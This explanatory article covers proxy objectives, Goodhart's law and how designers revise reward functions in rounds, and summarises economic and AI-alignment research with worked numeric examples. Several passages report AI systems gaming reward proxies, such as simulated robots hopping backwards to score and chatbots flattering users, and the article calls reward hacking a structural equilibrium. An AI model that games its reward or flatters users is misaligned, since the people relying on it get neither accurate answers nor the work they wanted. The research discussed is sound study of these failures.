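# Revising proxy objectives in rounds, and when repeated correction fails

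## What is a proxy objective, and what is a round of revision?

A proxy objective is a measurable stand-in for a goal that nobody can write down or measure in full. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Neth gives the examples of test scores as a stand-in for education, step counts for health, and GDP for welfare. In artificial intelligence, the stand-in is usually a numerical score, and a program searches for whatever behaviour raises it. Designers seldom get the score right at the first attempt, so they look at what the program did, change the score and run the program again. Researchers study how well this process works through both theory and experiments.

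### A recommendation system and its scores

YouTube's recommendation software has been through several such changes. At first it favoured videos that drew views. YouTube's post *Why We Focus on Watch Time* explains that this rewarded videos that were good at attracting clicks, including ones that people opened and then abandoned. A later post, *On YouTube's recommendation system*, describes a tennis fan who wants Wimbledon highlights, clicks on a promising thumbnail and gets a person in a bedroom talking about the match, then clicks again and gets another fan doing the same. The software counted each click as a success. In 2012 YouTube added watch time, meaning how long people spend watching, and views immediately fell by 20%.

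Watch time also left out something YouTube wanted. In the same post, its author concedes that some hours are worth more than others, since he had stayed up late watching random videos when he could have been learning a language. *YouTube Now Tracks 'Quality Watch Time'* (Bergen and Shaw, 2019) reported that critics inside and outside the company went further, saying that the focus on watch time rewarded outlandish and offensive material. YouTube disputes part of this. It says it has no evidence that "borderline" videos, which come close to breaking its rules, are more engaging on average, and that watch time rose by 0.5% over two and a half months after it demoted tabloid-style content. The extent of the harm is therefore open to argument, but the measure was clearly incomplete, because the company went on to add a term for quality. It now asks some viewers to rate videos from one to five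 stars and counts only time spent on videos rated four or five, which it calls "valued watchtime". Bergen and Shaw, relying partly on unnamed sources, described an internal measure named "quality watch time" that the company was using before it had settled how the measure should work.

The *true objective* is what the designer wants, whether or not anyone can write it down or measure it. YouTube's help page lists long-term viewer satisfaction as one of two goals of the system, but a website can't record satisfaction directly. The *proxy objective*, or *proxy*, is a simpler, measurable substitute, which in this case is watch time. An *omitted variable* is something that matters to the true objective but is missing from the proxy, such as whether viewers later regret watching or whether the video was true.

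The *optimiser* is whatever searches for high proxy scores. The ranking software is the obvious example, but video makers can be optimisers too. Some told YouTube that they had shortened their videos to improve the share that people watched to the end, and others said they had lengthened theirs to collect more minutes. YouTube told both groups that the trick might well fail. YouTube's staff also have a stake in the scores, since Bergen and Shaw report that the company's metrics help to determine pay.

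*Overoptimisation* means pushing the proxy up past the point where the true objective starts to fall. At first, more watch time is a sign of better recommendations, because the tennis fan has found the match. Later, the extra minutes may come from people who would rather have gone to bed, but watch time still rises. Neth calls the general pattern "proxy failure" and points out that with a badly chosen proxy, the true objective can fall from the first step.

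*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes the state of the world as a list of *L* numbers, one for each attribute the designer cares about. The true objective *U* depends on all *L* attributes. The proxy depends on only *J* of them, where *J* is smaller than *L*, and the remaining *L* − *J* are the omitted variables. The paper's example is a recommendation system with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Revenue is easy to measure, quality of engagement and diversity take more effort and money, and well-being is extremely hard to measure. The designers include only revenue and quality of engagement in the proxy, and as the system optimizes it, the true objective rises for a while and then drops.

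Besides proxies that leave out relevant variables, Neth mentions two other kinds. A designer may include all the right variables but weigh them wrongly, for example by giving *x* and *y* equal weight when one matters far more than the other. Or the proxy may be a quantity that nobody values for itself but that tends to accompany something they do value. YouTube, for example, counted clicks because people usually click on what they expect to enjoy. Each kind of proxy needs a different repair. An extra term can supply a missing variable, but a wrong weight has to be changed, and a bad correlate may need replacing altogether.

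### The four steps of a round

A *round of revision* is one pass through a loop of four steps. The designer **specifies** a proxy, and an optimiser **optimises** it. Somebody **inspects** the resulting behaviour and compares it with what the designer wanted. The designer then **edits** the proxy for the next round. A *patch* is a term, penalty or constraint that the designer adds to stop one observed fault.

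YouTube has revised its proxy several times, and adding survey scores was not the last revision. The company's post notes that someone may report being very satisfied with a video claiming that the Earth is flat. Becca Lewis, a Stanford researcher, made a similar point to Bergen and Shaw about a political channel that critics accuse of promoting white supremacy: its five latest videos had more than thirty times as many likes as dislikes, because most of its viewers agree with it. A proxy built from viewers' approval omits everyone else's stake in what those viewers watch. YouTube responded by having human evaluators rate videos for accuracy and potential harm, training software to imitate the ratings, and demoting videos the software marks as borderline. The company reports that these changes cut US watch time by 70% for borderline videos recommended from channels people did not subscribe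 to.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell remark that objectives in practice "are the subject of constant iteration", and they include this iteration in their model. At regular intervals, the human reviews everything that has happened so far, then keeps the proxy, sends a new one or switches the machine off. The human can switch it off without knowing what a better proxy would look like.

### Reinforcement learning in brief

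Much of the evidence on revision comes from *reinforcement learning*, a way of training a program by trial and error. The program acts in a real or simulated environment and receives numerical scores for what it does. A training algorithm then adjusts the program to make behaviour with a high total score more likely.

The *policy* is the rule a trained system uses to choose its actions or answers. A self-driving car's policy turns a traffic situation into steering and braking, and a chatbot's turns a question into a reply. In most current systems the policy is a neural network, and training changes the network's internal numbers.

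The *reward function* is the formula that produces the grades. In a driving simulator, it may add points for progress along the road and subtract points for coming too close to another vehicle. The reward function is a proxy, and *reward hacking* means scoring well on it through behaviour the designer did not want.

A *reward model* is a reward function learned from people's judgements rather than written by hand. Typically, people pick the better of two answers, and a neural network learns to give the preferred answer a higher score. The network can then score answers that no person has seen. YouTube does something similar with its surveys. Few viewers fill them in, so the company trained a model to predict how the rest would have answered, and it holds back some real responses to check the predictions.

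*Reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF, trains a policy against such a reward model. Chatbot developers use it to turn a network that can continue any text into one that gives answers people like. The reward model's grade is a prediction of human approval and can be wrong.

### Who does what

When a reward function is written by hand, one engineer or team does nearly everything except the optimising. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) describes how this works for the designer of a self-driving car. She picks a set of representative traffic situations, *M*₀, and chooses weights *w*₀ that make the car behave well in all of them. Planning software finds the best-scoring way to drive. She tests the car in simulation and on the road until she finds a situation where it drives badly, adds that situation to the set to get *M*₁, and chooses new weights *w*₁ that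 work for the larger set. With luck, the weights stop changing before the car goes on sale. The paper describes this as "a never ending process" for many systems, because the car keeps encountering road layouts and traffic that the designer did not foresee. A similar observation led Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, to propose that a robot should treat its reward function as evidence about what the designer wants, interpreted in light of the situations she had in mind when she wrote it.

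Language models have begun to do the engineer's part. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares systems in which a language model writes the reward function as code, training software produces a policy, and the language model reads the results and revises the code. In one run on a simulated button-pressing task, the model wrote eight candidate functions. The best function produced a policy that succeeded 89% of the time, and the worst produced a policy that never succeeded. The model then received statistics on how the value of each component of the best function had changed during training, and wrote a new version.

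Automating the loop complicates the inspection, because a program that inspects also needs a score. Two of the paper's authors watched recordings of simulated humanoid robots that were supposed to walk or crawl. Nine of the 67 trained policies had earned more than 75% of the benchmark's own reward, and the raters found the movement unnatural in all nine. Two raters make a small study, but the paper's authors also wrote simple scripts that earned comparable rewards by hopping backwards or rocking on the spot, which is hard to explain by the raters' taste.

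Some work revises rewards in rounds to speed up learning rather than to find out what the true objective is. In the general scheme of *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025), a teacher already has the original reward function and a target policy, and picks a new reward each round to suit the learner's latest policy.

A learned reward model divides the work among more people. The developer chooses the questions and writes instructions for the raters, but most of the proxy's content comes from the raters' choices, which they make without seeing a formula. The training algorithm optimises the policy, and then people, or models standing in for them, review samples of the new answers. To edit the proxy, the developer usually collects fresh judgements on those answers and retrains the reward model, sometimes adding a hand-written penalty. It is harder to say exactly what changed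 because the edit consists of thousands of comparisons rather than a line of code.

When a target is set for people, management or government specifies it, and the optimisers are the people who have to meet it and anyone whose business it affects. Goodhart (1997), in *Whither Now?*, describes an example from British monetary policy around 1980, which he saw from inside the Bank of England. The government elected in 1979 wanted lower inflation and gave the Bank a target for the growth of £M3, a broad measure of the money supply that includes interest-bearing bank deposits. In the summer of 1980 the Bank removed a limit on deposit growth and expected £M3 to rise by a little over 2% in the month, but it rose by nearly 5%. £M3 kept growing fast, yet incomes did not surge after it, and inflation fell at about the pace the government had wanted. Ministers and the Bank then retreated to several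 targets, some for narrow measures of money and some for broad ones. The link between £M3 and inflation broke down without any overoptimisation by the Bank, which kept missing the target.

### Goodhart's law

In 1970 Goodhart helped to show that the demand for money in Britain had a stable relation to incomes and interest rates. The Bank of England used the finding to argue for lifting its direct controls on lending, since interest rates alone could keep money growth in check if the relation held. The controls were lifted in 1971, and within a couple of years of his estimate the relation for broad money had broken down. Critics blamed lax policy, but Goodhart attributes much of the breakdown to the change of regime itself, which made banks compete so hard for deposits that some customers could arguably profit by borrowing money and depositing it again. Other countries had similar trouble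 in those years, and the measure that broke down worst was almost always the one the central bank had chosen as its preferred indicator.

He turned that observation into what he calls a "jocular footnote" in a paper on monetary policy for a conference at the Reserve Bank of Australia in 1975. In his later recollection, the footnote said that whenever a government relies on a statistical regularity for purposes of control, "that regularity will collapse". The abstract of an article on the European Central Bank by Goodhart (2006) has a softer version, in which the regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Most people know *Goodhart's law* in a shorter form:

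> When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure.

Writers usually credit this wording to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, whose article *'Improving ratings'* (1997) examined the auditing of British universities. The wording is broader than the footnote because it covers any measure and any target, and it gives no reason why the measure should fail. Later authors have distinguished several reasons, which cannot all be fixed in the same way.

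### The open question

Neth offers two ways to measure the loss from using a proxy. Let *s*\* be the state of the world that results from maximising the proxy. The first measure compares *s*\* with the best possible state, giving a loss of max *U*(*s*) − *U*(*s*\*). The second compares *s*\* with the starting point *s*₀, giving a loss of *U*(*s*₀) − *U*(*s*\*). A proxy that does badly by the first measure may still do well by the second, in which case using it was better than doing nothing.

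Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, under certain conditions, optimising a fixed and incomplete proxy eventually leads to bad results on the true objective, and that a designer who keeps changing the proxy can do better. Neth replies that their method requires the designer to measure every variable and how much each one currently matters, and that designers use proxies because they can't measure such things. Real designers do revise their proxies, but they notice some faults and miss others, and each revision gives the optimiser a new score to work on. Does repeated revision close the gap between the proxy and the true objective, or does the gap reopen faster than designers can close it?

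## Why do designers leave out things they care about?

A designer may leave a variable out because it is hard or impossible to measure, like community well-being in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's recommendation system. She may know that many things matter and decide that listing them all would take too much thought. She may make a mistake, such as forgetting to penalise a car for running red lights even though its software already detects them. Or the variable may never have changed in the situations she had in mind, so she had no prompt to consider it. The cause affects how much revision can help. A mistake is easy to fix once somebody spots it, but another round of inspection won't produce a way to measure well-being.

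The work of listing what matters grows quickly when the parts of a system interact. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, consider AI agents that use several tools. An agent can misuse a single tool or combine two badly, for instance by feeding one's output into the other at the wrong moment. Ten tools form 45 pairs and twenty form 190, so doubling the tools roughly quadruples the pairs. Only some pairs interact, but in their model the number that do still grows with the square of the number of tools. A single test of whether the whole task succeeded could cover many pairs at once, though it wouldn't show which pair had caused a failure.

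### Contracts with gaps

Economists and legal scholars found the same problem in contracts. A *complete contract* would state what a worker or supplier receives for every action in every possible state of the world. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) gives the example of an order for a hundred pounds of peas, due next Tuesday, for $200. The order doesn't cover a hurricane that destroys the crop, or peas that arrive rotten, even though it looks complete.

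"Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment" compares the reasons for gaps in contracts with the reasons for faulty reward functions. People who write contracts or reward functions can't think of everything, and they sometimes decide that covering another contingency isn't worth the effort. Contracts also omit things that a court couldn't observe or verify. Similarly, designers may leave out a reward that no known technique can get a system to learn. Two firms that expect to learn more later may deliberately sign an incomplete contract and plan to renegotiate it, just as a designer may release a rough reward function and plan to revise it.

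Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that misspecified rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable", and that designers should look for the best incomplete reward. They base this on the analogy and don't estimate how common each cause is. They acknowledge that the analogy is weak in one respect, because a worker arrives with her own interests and bargains over her pay, while a program starts with whatever goal its designer supplies. But they argue that a conflict of interest still arises when the supplied reward differs from what the designer values.

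People cope with incomplete contracts because much of what binds them is unwritten. Suppose a firm pays a worker for each box she carries across a room, and one day a vase stands in her path. The contract doesn't mention vases, but she walks around it because she expects that breaking it would lose her money, damage her reputation or make her feel guilty. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes will knock the vase over. The obvious fix is to penalize broken vases, but the right penalty depends on the circumstances. If the boxes hold medical equipment for trauma patients, nobody cares about the vase, unless perhaps it is sacred. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore conjecture that any robust solution will need AI systems that can predict which actions a community would condemn.

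### Two tasks and one measure

An optimiser doesn't simply leave an omitted variable alone, which makes the omission more harmful. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) gave the standard explanation in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, which studied workers with several duties, only some of which an employer can measure. Pay for a measured duty makes people work harder but also draws their attention away from their other duties.

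One of their examples is a contractor who remodels a house. He can spend his hours on careful work, which the homeowner can't measure, or on finishing on time, which she can. Suppose he is content to work eight hours a day for a fixed wage and doesn't mind how he divides them. Suppose also that a day's work is worth 100 × √(*c* × *p*) dollars to her, where *c* is the hours he spends on care and *p* the hours he spends on punctuality. She asks for four of each and gets $400 of value. Then she adds a bonus for punctuality. Both kinds of work tire him equally, but only punctuality earns him extra, so he moves all his hours to it and perhaps works a ninth. The value of the day's work falls to 100 × √(0 × 9), which is zero.

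Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that in this kind of case the best contract has no bonus at all, because any bonus, however small, has the same effect. The result needs two strong assumptions: a job done without care is worthless, and the contractor finds the two tasks perfectly interchangeable. They relax both in an example about teachers, whose pupils' basic skills show up in tests while their higher-order thinking doesn't. If the tests are exact and the teacher does some of both kinds of teaching, the best rate of pay per unit of basic skills is

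> α = *B*₁ − *B*₂ × (*C*₁₂ / *C*₂₂)

*B*₁ and *B*₂ are the values of one more unit of basic skills and of higher-order thinking. The *C* terms describe the teacher's cost of effort, and the fraction *C*₁₂ / *C*₂₂ is the amount of unmeasured teaching that each extra unit of measured teaching displaces. Say the two values are 10 and 8. If each unit of measured teaching displaces half a unit of unmeasured teaching, the best rate is 10 − 4 = 6. If it displaces one and a half units, the rate is 10 − 12 = −2, and the school should not reward test results at all. The harm from an incomplete measure therefore depends on whether the two kinds of teaching compete. They can also help each other, which makes the fraction negative. For example, pupils who read fluently may be easier to teach to argue about books. If each unit of measured teaching adds half a unit of unmeasured teaching, the best rate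 rises to 10 + 4 = 14.

Holmstrom and Milgrom cite how firms pay people as evidence. Electronics companies tended to employ their own sales staff rather than use independent agents when individual sales were hard to measure. Managers of company-owned fast-food restaurants typically received no incentive pay, while franchisees running near-identical restaurants kept at least 90% of sales after royalties. These practices roughly match what the theory recommends, but they support it only indirectly because they don't measure how much effort a bonus would have diverted.

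Wang and Huang apply the model to AI. Their agent responds partly to its evaluation and partly to the true objective, which it has absorbed to some degree. The weight on the evaluation is λ, a number between 0 and 1. Suppose two qualities matter equally but the evaluation covers only one, and the output of each is the square root of the effort spent on it. The ideal split of 100 units of effort is 50 and 50, for a total value of 14.1. With λ at 0.5, the agent spends 80 units on the covered quality and 20 on the other, and the value falls only to 13.4. With λ at 0.9, the split is 99 to 1 and the value is 10.9.

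They conclude that reward hacking is "a structural equilibrium, not a correctable bug", which is a stronger claim than their central proof supports. The proof shows that the agent falls short of the ideal split of effort, but using the agent could still be much better than having no agent. The proof also assumes that each quality has its own separate returns to effort, so it doesn't cover tasks that help each other, as with the teacher who gains from drilling the basics.

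In the multitask model, a designer is sometimes right to leave out something she cares about. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give the example of a self-driving car, where speed is easy to reward and making room for other drivers is hard to reward. If the designer rewards speed less strongly than she could, a weak, unreliable reward for cooperative driving may have some effect. The model also implies that adding a term to the proxy can do damage even when the term measures something valuable, if it draws effort away from what the proxy still omits.

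### Treating the reward as evidence

If a variable never changed in the design environment, we can't infer from the written reward how much the designer cares about it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues built inverse reward design on this observation. In their example, an engineer named Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass where it can. She expects lawns and dirt paths, and she tests her reward on those. If the robot later comes to a patch of lava and takes her reward literally, it may drive straight in, because the reward contains no penalty for lava.

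The reward for a route is a weighted sum, *w* · *φ*, where *φ* counts what the route contains, such as steps on grass or steps on lava, and *w* holds the weight on each. Alice wrote the weights *w̃*, and the robot has to estimate the true weights. It first works out how it would behave under *w̃* in the design environment, and records the average counts *φ̃*. Then it considers each candidate *w* for the true weights. Alice is more likely to have written *w̃* if the resulting behaviour scores well under *w*:

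> P(*w̃* | *w*) ∝ exp(β *w* · *φ̃*)

The number β expresses how good a designer Alice is. Bayes' rule turns this around into a probability for each candidate:

> P(*w* | *w̃*) ∝ P(*w*) × exp(β *w* · *φ̃*) / *Z*(*w*)

*Z*(*w*) sums the same exponential over all the rewards Alice could have written. It stops the robot from favouring a candidate merely because almost any reward would have scored well under that candidate.

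Every route in the design environment has a lava count of zero, so the lava weight drops out of both *w* · *φ̃* and *Z*(*w*). If the robot began with independent beliefs about each weight, seeing the reward doesn't change its belief about the lava weight. Its belief about the grass weight does change, because Alice's reward produced routes that went around the grass.

Uncertainty alone doesn't make the robot careful. Suppose it assigns equal probability to lava weights of −10, 0 and +10. The average is zero, so a planner that maximises expected reward treats lava as harmless and takes the short cut. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the robot sample possible weights and choose the route with the best worst case. The short cut scores very badly under the weight of −10, so the robot takes a detour over dirt.

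They tested this on simulated maps. The design maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, the test maps were 5% lava, and they measured how often the robot entered lava across runs. The cautious robot avoided lava far more reliably than one that followed the reward literally. This was also true in a harder version, where the robot received 50 raw numbers for each square and had no lava detector. Every method did much worse when a classifier first sorted each square into dirt, grass or target, because the classifier could label lava as a target.

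The robot's caution also makes it avoid good surprises, such as the giant pot of gold in the paper's example. The method assumes, as *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) restates it, that the designer knows the true reward implicitly and that the proxy she picks produces nearly the best behaviour in the design environment. The robot must also know what that environment was and which other rewards she could have written. The experiments included no human designers, and the simple model of designers' errors does not account for systematic bias.

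Because of that last gap, inverse reward design suits variables that never changed during design, but it can mislead when the designer overlooked something that was present. Suppose the design maps had contained flower beds, and Alice hadn't noticed her robot driving across them. The driving would count as evidence that she doesn't mind, and the robot would keep doing it with more confidence. More design environments give her more chances to notice. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) lets the designer write a separate reward for each of several environments, then combines the rewards as separate pieces of evidence. It reports less work for designers and better results.

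### What an added term can repair

A small calculation shows how much an added term helps with each of Neth's three kinds of proxy. Suppose *x* and *y* share a budget that limits *x*² + *y*² to 100, the form of limit Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use in their recommendation example.

| Fault in the proxy | True objective | Proxy | Optimiser's choice of (*x*, *y*) | True value reached | Best possible |
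|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omits a variable | *x* + *y* | *x* | (10, 0) | 10 | 14.1 |
| Wrong weights | 3*x* + *y* | *x* + *y* | (7.1, 7.1) | 28.3 | 31.6 |
| Only correlates | *x* | *y* | (0, 10) | 0 | 10 |

When the proxy omits *y*, adding *y* with the right weight closes the whole gap. But adding a new variable doesn't help if the proxy already includes every variable and only the weights are wrong. Adding 2*x* would change the weight on *x* from 1 to 3, but the designer has to know that 3 is correct. Wang and Huang attribute flattery by chatbots to wrong weights. Raters find it hard to tell a correct but unwelcome answer from a wrong but pleasing one, so the reward model gives too much weight to pleasing the user and too little to accuracy, though both affect its scores.

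To fully correct a proxy that only correlates with the goal, a designer has to remove the wrong term as well as add the right one. Adding *x* makes the proxy *x* + *y*, and the optimiser still puts half the budget into *y*, which nobody wants. The true value rises from 0 to 7.1, and it reaches 10 only when the designer removes *y*. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated this fault with two sensors that both recognised the target in the design maps. In the test maps, the first sensor read lava as the target and the second read it as grass. A literal robot that relied on the first sensor could head for the lava, while the cautious robot went to a target that both sensors recognised.

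Adding a term also requires a way to measure the missing variable. If there isn't one, the designer has to add something that tends to correlate with it, as YouTube did when it used predicted survey ratings to stand in for satisfaction. The new proxy takes some account of satisfaction, but it depends on a correlation, and such correlations can disappear under optimisation.

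## What does optimisation do to a variable the objective omits?

In the small calculation above, the optimiser gave nothing to any variable the proxy left out. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this happens with every incomplete proxy in a broad class of problems, however the optimiser searches. Their proof doesn't establish that the designer ends up worse off. That requires further conditions, and most of the disagreement about the model is over what those conditions should be.

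### The model

The designer wants more of each of the *L* attributes in the model, so the true objective *U* rises whenever one attribute rises and the others stay the same. Every attribute uses up some limited resource, such as money or users' attention. A cost function *C* measures how far a state exceeds the available resources, and the optimiser can reach only states where *C* is zero or less. Each attribute also has a lower bound. A recommendation system, for instance, can't offer less variety than one video repeated for ever.

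The proxy also rises with each of the *J* attributes it includes. The optimiser starts from the present state and changes the world step by step until the proxy is as close as possible to its highest attainable value. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume almost nothing else about how the optimiser chooses its steps, so their results apply to both crude and sophisticated search methods.

### Why omitted attributes fall to their minimum

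Their Theorem 1 shows that if optimisation settles, every omitted attribute ends at its lower bound.

To see why, suppose the optimiser has finished in a state where variety, which the proxy omits, is still above its minimum. Every attribute uses resources, so reducing variety slightly frees some without changing the proxy. The optimiser can then use those resources to increase an attribute the proxy includes, which raises the proxy and contradicts the assumption that it had finished. The same argument applies to any omitted attribute, so all of them must be at their minimum in the final state.

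Before the theorem was proved, the computer scientist Stuart Russell had written, in a passage Neth quotes, that a system whose objective covers only some of the variables "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". Rohin Shah, who reviewed the paper in the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI safety research, explains that the system takes the resources that were supporting the omitted attribute and uses them elsewhere.

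Neth points out that the proof requires the proxy, but not the true objective, to increase with the attributes the proxy includes. It therefore also covers proxies that only correlate with the goal. Suppose the designer wants *x* but rewards *y*, which correlates with it. The optimiser reduces *x* to its minimum if that allows more *y*, and the correlation disappears.

The proof assumes that increasing any attribute uses more resources, because otherwise cutting one might free none. In a published review, a referee for the NeurIPS conference complained that assumptions of this kind "are doing a lot of work". Theorem 1 covers variables that compete with the proxy for resources, but not tasks that help each other, as a teacher's two tasks sometimes do. Anyone applying it to a real system has to show that the variables compete.

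### A recommendation system in numbers

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's recommendation example, the true objective is the sum of advertising revenue (*A*), engagement quality (*B*), diversity (*C*) and well-being (*D*). User attention and screen space are limited, so the squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100. The system starts with a chronological or random ranking, which is good for diversity and well-being.

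The paper gives no starting values, so suppose the four attributes start at (3, 3, 6, 6) and none can fall below zero. The true objective starts at 18, and the squares add to 90, which leaves 10 units of resources unused. The designer tells the system to maximise *A* + *B*. Suppose the system raises *A* and *B* together, using the spare resources first and then taking equally from *C* and *D*.

| *A* and *B*, each | *C* and *D*, each | Proxy (*A* + *B*) | True objective |
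|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 6 | 18 |
| 3.74 | 6 | 7.5 | 19.5 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6 | 3.74 | 12 | 19.5 |
| 6.68 | 2.32 | 13.4 | 18 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The true objective reaches 20, the highest value possible under the limit, and then falls. Once *A* and *B* pass 6.68, the designer would have been better off keeping the original ranking. The proxy rises throughout, so the designer can't detect the fall by watching it. In the last step, which is the worst trade-off in the table, the system gives up all the remaining diversity and well-being to raise the proxy by 0.14.

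Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell explain the turn through *sensitivity*, which is how much the true objective gains per unit of resource spent on one attribute in the present state. For attribute *i* it is

> (∂*U*/∂*sᵢ*) ÷ (∂*C*/∂*sᵢ*)

An attribute's sensitivity is the value of a small increase in it divided by the resources that increase uses. In this example, it equals 1 divided by twice the attribute's level. At the start, sensitivity is 1/6 for revenue and 1/12 for diversity, so moving a unit of resource from diversity to revenue gains twice as much as it loses. At (5, 5, 5, 5), every sensitivity is 1/10, and no exchange helps. At (7, 7, 1, 1), sensitivity is 1/14 for revenue and 1/2 for diversity, so the same exchange loses seven times what it gains, but it still increases the proxy.

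Suppose the designer notices that diversity has collapsed and adds *C* to the proxy. The optimiser now divides the whole budget among three attributes.

| Proxy | Final state (*A*, *B*, *C*, *D*) | True objective | Change from 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A* | (10, 0, 0, 0) | 10 | −8 |
| *A* + *B* | (7.07, 7.07, 0, 0) | 14.1 | −3.9 |
| *A* + *B* + *C* | (5.77, 5.77, 5.77, 0) | 17.3 | −0.7 |
| *A* + *B* + *C* + *D* | (5, 5, 5, 5) | 20 | +2 |

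The patch recovers most of the loss, but the platform is still worse off than at the start because well-being is zero. Adding a term protects the attribute it names but not well-being, which the designer is likely to add last because it is the hardest to measure. Only the proxy with all four terms ends above 18.

The outcome also depends on the starting point. If the platform had begun at (3, 3, 5.5, 5.5), with a true value of 17, optimising the three-term proxy would have left it slightly better off. From a better starting point, optimising an incomplete proxy can add less value and destroy more.

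An omission does limited damage here because the attributes are added together. With a hundred equally valuable attributes under the same kind of limit, optimising a proxy that included 99 of them would achieve 99.5% of the best possible value. If the attributes were instead multiplied, as care and punctuality were for the homeowner whose contractor stopped being careful, a single attribute at zero would make the whole outcome worthless, however many others the proxy included. We can therefore infer little about the damage from the number of missing terms unless we also know how the attributes combine.

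### A complete list with the wrong weights

A designer who includes all four attributes still has to weight them. Suppose she makes revenue count ten times as much as each of the others, so the proxy is 10*A* + *B* + *C* + *D*. The optimiser chooses about (9.85, 0.99, 0.99, 0.99), where the true objective is 12.8. That is worse than omitting diversity and well-being and weighting the other two correctly.

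Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) generalise the point in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*. They consider proxies that rise with every attribute the designer cares about and differ from the true objective only in how they trade one attribute against another. Optimising such a proxy leads to the *Pareto frontier*, the set of states where no attribute can rise unless another falls. They show in Theorem 6.1 that, when the attainable states are bounded, optimising some proxy of this kind brings the true objective down to a given level or below if and only if the frontier contains a state that bad. In their example, an AI system runs a restaurant using a proxy that rises with both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. One such proxy is highest when the restaurant serves as many meals as possible and satisfaction is zero.

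The theorem shows that harmful weights exist, but Cross and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't establish how likely a designer is to choose them. The theorem also implies a limit on the harm. In the four-attribute example, the worst state on the frontier is worth 10, so no complete proxy can lead to a state worth less. But including every term in the proxy doesn't guarantee an improvement, which weakens any plan that relies only on finding missing terms.

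### How bad the final state can be

None of these proxies leads to disaster. The attributes stop at zero, and a lower bound below zero wouldn't change the result. The limit applies to the squares of the attributes, so a diversity of −1 would use as much of the budget as a diversity of 1, and the optimiser would gain nothing by making diversity negative.

A two-variable example from Neth behaves differently. The true objective is *x* + *y*, which he suggests reading as happiness and beauty, and the proxy is *x* alone. The limit on resources is

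> 2^*x* + 2^*y* ≤ 20

With a lower bound of zero on both variables, the optimiser ends at about (4.25, 0), where the true objective is 4.25. If *y* can fall to −10, the optimiser ends at about (4.32, −10), where the true objective is −5.7. This loses ten units of beauty to gain 0.07 units of happiness. If *y* can fall to −100, the true objective ends near −96.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's Theorem 2 describes when this kind of unlimited loss can occur. If a condition called *compactness* holds, optimising any incomplete proxy eventually brings the true objective to or below any chosen level, provided that some omitted attribute has a low enough lower bound for that level. If compactness fails, at least one incomplete proxy can be optimised in a way that avoids this unlimited loss.

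The compactness condition applies to the set of states that the available resources allow, ignoring the lower bounds, and where the true objective is at least some chosen level. For every level, this set must be closed, meaning that it includes its own edges, and bounded, meaning that it does not extend forever in any direction. Loosely, moving far enough in any direction must lead either to a state that the resources don't allow or to one that the designer considers too bad.

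Neth gives a case where compactness fails. The limit is *x* + *y* ≤ 5, the true objective is *x* + 2*y* and the proxy is *y*. The optimiser gains one unit of *y* for each unit of *x* it gives up, and a unit of *y* is worth twice as much. If *x* can't go below zero, the final state is (0, 5), worth 10. If *x* can go down to −100, the final state is (−100, 105), worth 110. The omitted variable still falls to its minimum, as Theorem 1 implies, but each exchange leaves the designer better off. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell allow for such cases, remarking that the outcome of Theorem 1 "may not even be suboptimal".

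Their Proposition 1 gives three conditions that together are enough for compactness:

- The sensitivity of each attribute never rises as the attribute grows, and eventually approaches zero.
- The true objective and the cost are each a sum of separate terms, one per attribute, so that the value or cost of an attribute doesn't depend on the others.
- A further unit of any attribute always costs at least some fixed minimum.

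Together these conditions make each transfer worse than the last. As the optimiser puts more resources into the proxy's attributes, each unit adds less to the true objective, while taking a unit from an omitted attribute does at least as much damage as before. Beyond some point, every transfer loses more than it gains. If the lower bound is far enough away, the transfers can continue long enough to cause a loss of any size.

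The conditions are sufficient but not necessary. Neth's happiness and beauty example fails the last condition, because the cost of *y* is almost zero when *y* is very negative, but the example is still compact. The condition on separate terms is a strong assumption to make about real values. It excludes the homeowner's case, where punctual work is worth more to her if it is also careful.

The referee who disliked the assumptions also thought that Theorem 2 nearly restates them, because it amounts to the claim that going arbitrarily far must be harmful unless there is a harmless way to do so. That is roughly right, though the theorem does turn a vague worry into a condition that people can check. The referee raised the paper's score after its authors promised a simpler presentation. Another referee rejected the set-up because it assumes an AI system that can affect everything people care about,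 whereas engineers build and test systems for limited tasks. In the model, a limited system has high lower bounds, because it can do only so much harm to whatever its designers omitted. The objection is weaker for the agents with many tools that Wang and Huang describe.

### Neth's objections

Neth argues that compactness is too weak to explain why proxies fail. According to Theorem 2, optimisation would be harmful if the variables' lower bounds were low, but they may not be. In his example, neither variable can fall below zero. Maximising *x* from a starting point of (3, 3) reduces the true objective from 6 to 4.25, but from (2, 2) it raises the true objective from 4 to 4.25. The true objective, the proxy and the resource limit are the same in both cases, so compactness holds in both, but using the proxy does harm only in the first.

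Neth proposes two measures of loss, one relative to the best attainable state and one relative to doing nothing. The best attainable state is about (3.32, 3.32), worth 6.64, and both designers end 2.4 below it. Compared with doing nothing, the designer who began at (3, 3) loses 1.75 and the other gains 0.25.

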